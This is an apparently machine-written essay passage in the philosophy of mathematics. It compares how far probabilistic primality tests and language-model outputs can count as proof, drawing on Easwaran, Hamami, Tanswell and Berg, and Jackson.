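- Some proofs lack even certainty on the condition that nobody made a mistake, because they leave out steps. Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem without a full proof, and the first one appeared decades later.
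- A priori knowledge doesn't separate the two either. If a long calculation on paper or on a computer can provide it, a primality test should be able to as well.

The mathematicians Jonathan Borwein and David Bailey made a similar point about Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which they thought perhaps only 50 or 100 people could fully digest. If there is even a 1% chance that all of them missed the same subtle error, many computational results are more secure than the proof. A composite number has at most a 0.4% chance of passing just four rounds of the Miller–Rabin primality test.

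This reasoning helps a language model less, because a high rate of right answers isn't enough. A program that calls every odd number of about 77 digits composite is right 98.9% of the time, since only about 2 in 177 are prime, but its answer is no evidence about the particular number. Easwaran compares such cases to a lottery, where the holder of one ticket in a million can be almost sure of losing without having any evidence about that ticket. A primality test does better because a prime always passes and Rabin's theorem limits how often a composite does. For a language model, someone would have to measure how often it calls false statements true, as well as how often it is right.

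Easwaran accepts Fallis's points for the sake of argument but proposes another difference, which he calls transferability. A proof is transferable if a suitable expert becomes convinced just by considering its steps. An author can publish the bases used in a primality test along with every calculation for readers to check, but readers still have to trust that the author chose the bases at random. A composite such as 1891 passes the test for hundreds of bases, so a dishonest author could list a hundred of them with correct calculations and make it look prime.

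A fixed public list of bases, such as successive digits of π, would stop authors from choosing bases to suit a number. They could still construct a composite number that passes the test for every base on the list, as Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues did for the software libraries whose bases they could predict.

The reader could instead rerun the test with new bases. Easwaran replies that this produces new evidence rather than transferring the old evidence. Experimental scientists accept results on this basis, and he leaves open whether mathematicians should too. Fallis agrees that the aims of the mathematical community matter but denies that transferability explains why mathematicians completely reject probabilistic proofs. The test is easy to rerun, which supports Fallis, because a sceptical reader can get strong evidence without trusting the author.

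Neither a passed primality test nor a language model's bare answer is transferable, since neither convinces a reader who knows nothing about how it was produced. A correct proof written by a model is transferable, because an expert can check its steps regardless of where they came from. Rerunning the primality test with new bases gives more independent evidence about the number, whereas a model asked the same question again may repeat its mistake.

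Hamami, in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, concedes that proofs and probabilistic tests are on an equal footing in reliability. More checking makes a proof more reliable, just as more rounds do for a test, and in theory neither has an upper limit. He argues that they differ over time because mathematicians correct their mistakes. A proof with repairable mistakes should therefore become fully correct after finitely many rounds of checking, and it then guarantees that the theorem is true. A primality test always leaves some doubt unless it tries more than a quarter of the possible bases, which for a 77-digit number means at least 10⁷⁵ bases.

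Hamami's argument has a weakness, because mathematicians can't tell when they have corrected the last mistake in a proof. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found its flaw until 1890. Hamami regards this as a rare exception and cites the low retraction rate of major mathematics journals and the success of formal checks, but both are evidence from experience. The guarantee follows from a correct proof, but the belief that a particular proof is now correct depends on how well mathematicians usually check.

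This standard also puts a primality test and a model's answer without a proof in the same category. But when a model writes out a proof, mathematicians can correct it like any other, as OpenAI's revisions of its manuscripts show.

### Whether a reliable model will go on as before

Tanswell and Berg argue that no record of success, however good, can give a model's output the status of a mathematical proof. Training and testing both use finitely many examples, and many rules fit any finite set. They borrow the example of "quus" from Saul Kripke's book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. This operation gives the same results as "plus" until the total passes some number that nobody has yet reached, and different results after that. A model that had learned quus would have passed every test of addition so far. The deviation could also depend on context, so that the model treats 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except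 on the 1,389th line of a proof.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's repeated failure on 35 × 43, in the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, is a small-scale version of this.

One objection is that people also learn from finitely many examples, so the argument would undermine trust in mathematicians too. Tanswell and Berg answer that they are not raising a general sceptical doubt. People share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely extrapolate differently from one another and that such differences are easy to correct. Language models are more like an alien intelligence, and they are already known to respond in strange and unpredictable ways.

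This answer saves the argument from proving too much, but it also weakens the conclusion. If long experience helps to justify trust in people, then enough experience could in principle help to justify trust in models. Moreover, the evidence of strange behaviour comes from models that make mistakes. Tanswell and Berg report that early models could prove that √2 is irrational but often failed on √3, and that newer ones do much better. The model they imagine has a perfect record, so it would provide no such evidence.

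Shared biology helps explain why people extrapolate alike, so it gives us a reason besides track record to expect a person to be reliable. For a language model, researchers would have to find such a reason by studying how the model works.

The argument also applies to computer hardware. The faulty Pentium's division agreed with true division except on certain numbers, much as quus agrees with plus. If the only problem with language models were that we can test them on only finitely many inputs, a primality test run on a chip would be in the same position.

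Even so, a measured limit covers only the kinds of task that were sampled, whereas Rabin's theorem covers numbers nobody has tested. If a model gets 300,000 randomly drawn proof tasks right, the rule of three limits its failure rate on such tasks to one in 100,000 at 95% confidence, whatever rule it has learned. A quirk on line 1,389 causes failures no more often than proofs get that long. But the limit might not hold for new kinds of task if the model had learned a rule like quus, which goes wrong on exactly those sums that are larger than any tried before.

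Tanswell and Berg also doubt that human checking can make up for this. Mathematicians know where their colleagues tend to make mistakes, but a model's mistakes can occur anywhere, even in routine passages, and its fluent style hides them. As models improve and errors become rarer, people find it harder to stay alert. A proof assistant doesn't get tired, but they object that a model may mistranslate the informal proof into formal language. The formal proof might then pass because the translation made the theorem trivial or added an assumption.

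EasyProver's frozen statements and approved axioms deal with part of this problem. A person only has to compare the statement with its translation, which is much less work than checking the whole proof.

### What a primality test takes from experience

The strongest argument against sharply dividing proved from measured reliability is that no one can use a proved bound without trusting a machine. In *What is a Theorem?*, Jackson (2018) notes that mathematicians already accept theorems on the basis of computer calculations, such as the theorem that 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1 is prime. Formal methods may show that the program and the chip's design are correct, but a physical device can still fail because of a defect, tampering or an electromagnetic pulse. People trust computers because computers have worked well in the past, and anyone who doubts a result can only run another physical experiment.

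Random numbers also require trust. Rabin's theorem assumes that the bases are random, but most software uses pseudorandom numbers, which come from a fixed procedure and pass statistical tests. People trust physical sources of randomness because the underlying processes appear to behave randomly.

Jackson imagines a mathematician, Mel, who accepts a computer's report that it has checked a proof, ignoring the tiny chance of a hardware failure. Mel rejects the result of a primality test, however, because there is an equally tiny chance that the randomly chosen bases failed to reveal a composite number. Jackson finds this inconsistent, since if Mel already relies on empirical evidence, Mel should judge it by its strength, not by whether the computer used random numbers. Jackson adds that when a number passes the test, this is evidence that a proof of its primality exists, because trying enough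 further bases would produce one.

A simple sum shows how much rests on the machine. Let h be the probability that a hardware or software fault makes a composite pass. Then

probability that a composite passes ≤ 4⁻ᵏ + h

Jackson gives no value for h and suggests that someone try to measure it. The table assumes one in a trillion.

| Rounds k | Rabin's limit | Limit including faults |
|---|---|---|
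| 10 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 20 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 520 billion |
| 30 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in a trillion |
| 50 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in a trillion |

Beyond about 20 rounds of a primality test, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from h, the chance of a fault in the chips or the code, and no theorem about primes can reduce it. The test's failure rate in use is therefore partly an empirical matter, like that of a language model. A measured rate even has an advantage, because testing a model means running the whole system, so the result already includes such faults, as long as they occur as often in use as in the test.

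Jackson extends his claim to any randomized algorithm that provides comparable evidence. A language model is a randomized algorithm, but getting comparable evidence from one would be very hard. By the rule of three, matching the limit for thirty rounds would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ tests without a failure. Even matching the assumed fault rate of one in a trillion would take three trillion tests without a failure, each reliably graded.

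The two also differ in which assumptions are empirical and how well those assumptions have held up.

| Assumption | Needed for | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| The chip calculates correctly | primality test | very good, with rare faults such as the Pentium's |
| The code follows the algorithm and draws random bases | primality test | mixed, since several libraries broke the conditions |
| Inputs in use resemble the test inputs | measured rate of a model | often false, as when thresholds chosen on one benchmark failed on another |
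| The grader is right | measured rate of a model | often false, as in SWE-bench Verified |

People can test the assumptions about the machine without knowing which numbers it will receive. A chip's record on other calculations is evidence about how it will handle a new number, and inspecting the code can show whether the program draws its bases properly. But the assumption about a model's inputs concerns what users will ask, so evidence for it has to come from those users and can go out of date.

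A user can also rerun a primality test on a different processor with different code and new random bases. A fault in the first machine is then unlikely to affect the second result. Running a language model on a different processor also guards against hardware faults, but not against errors caused by the weights, which stay the same.
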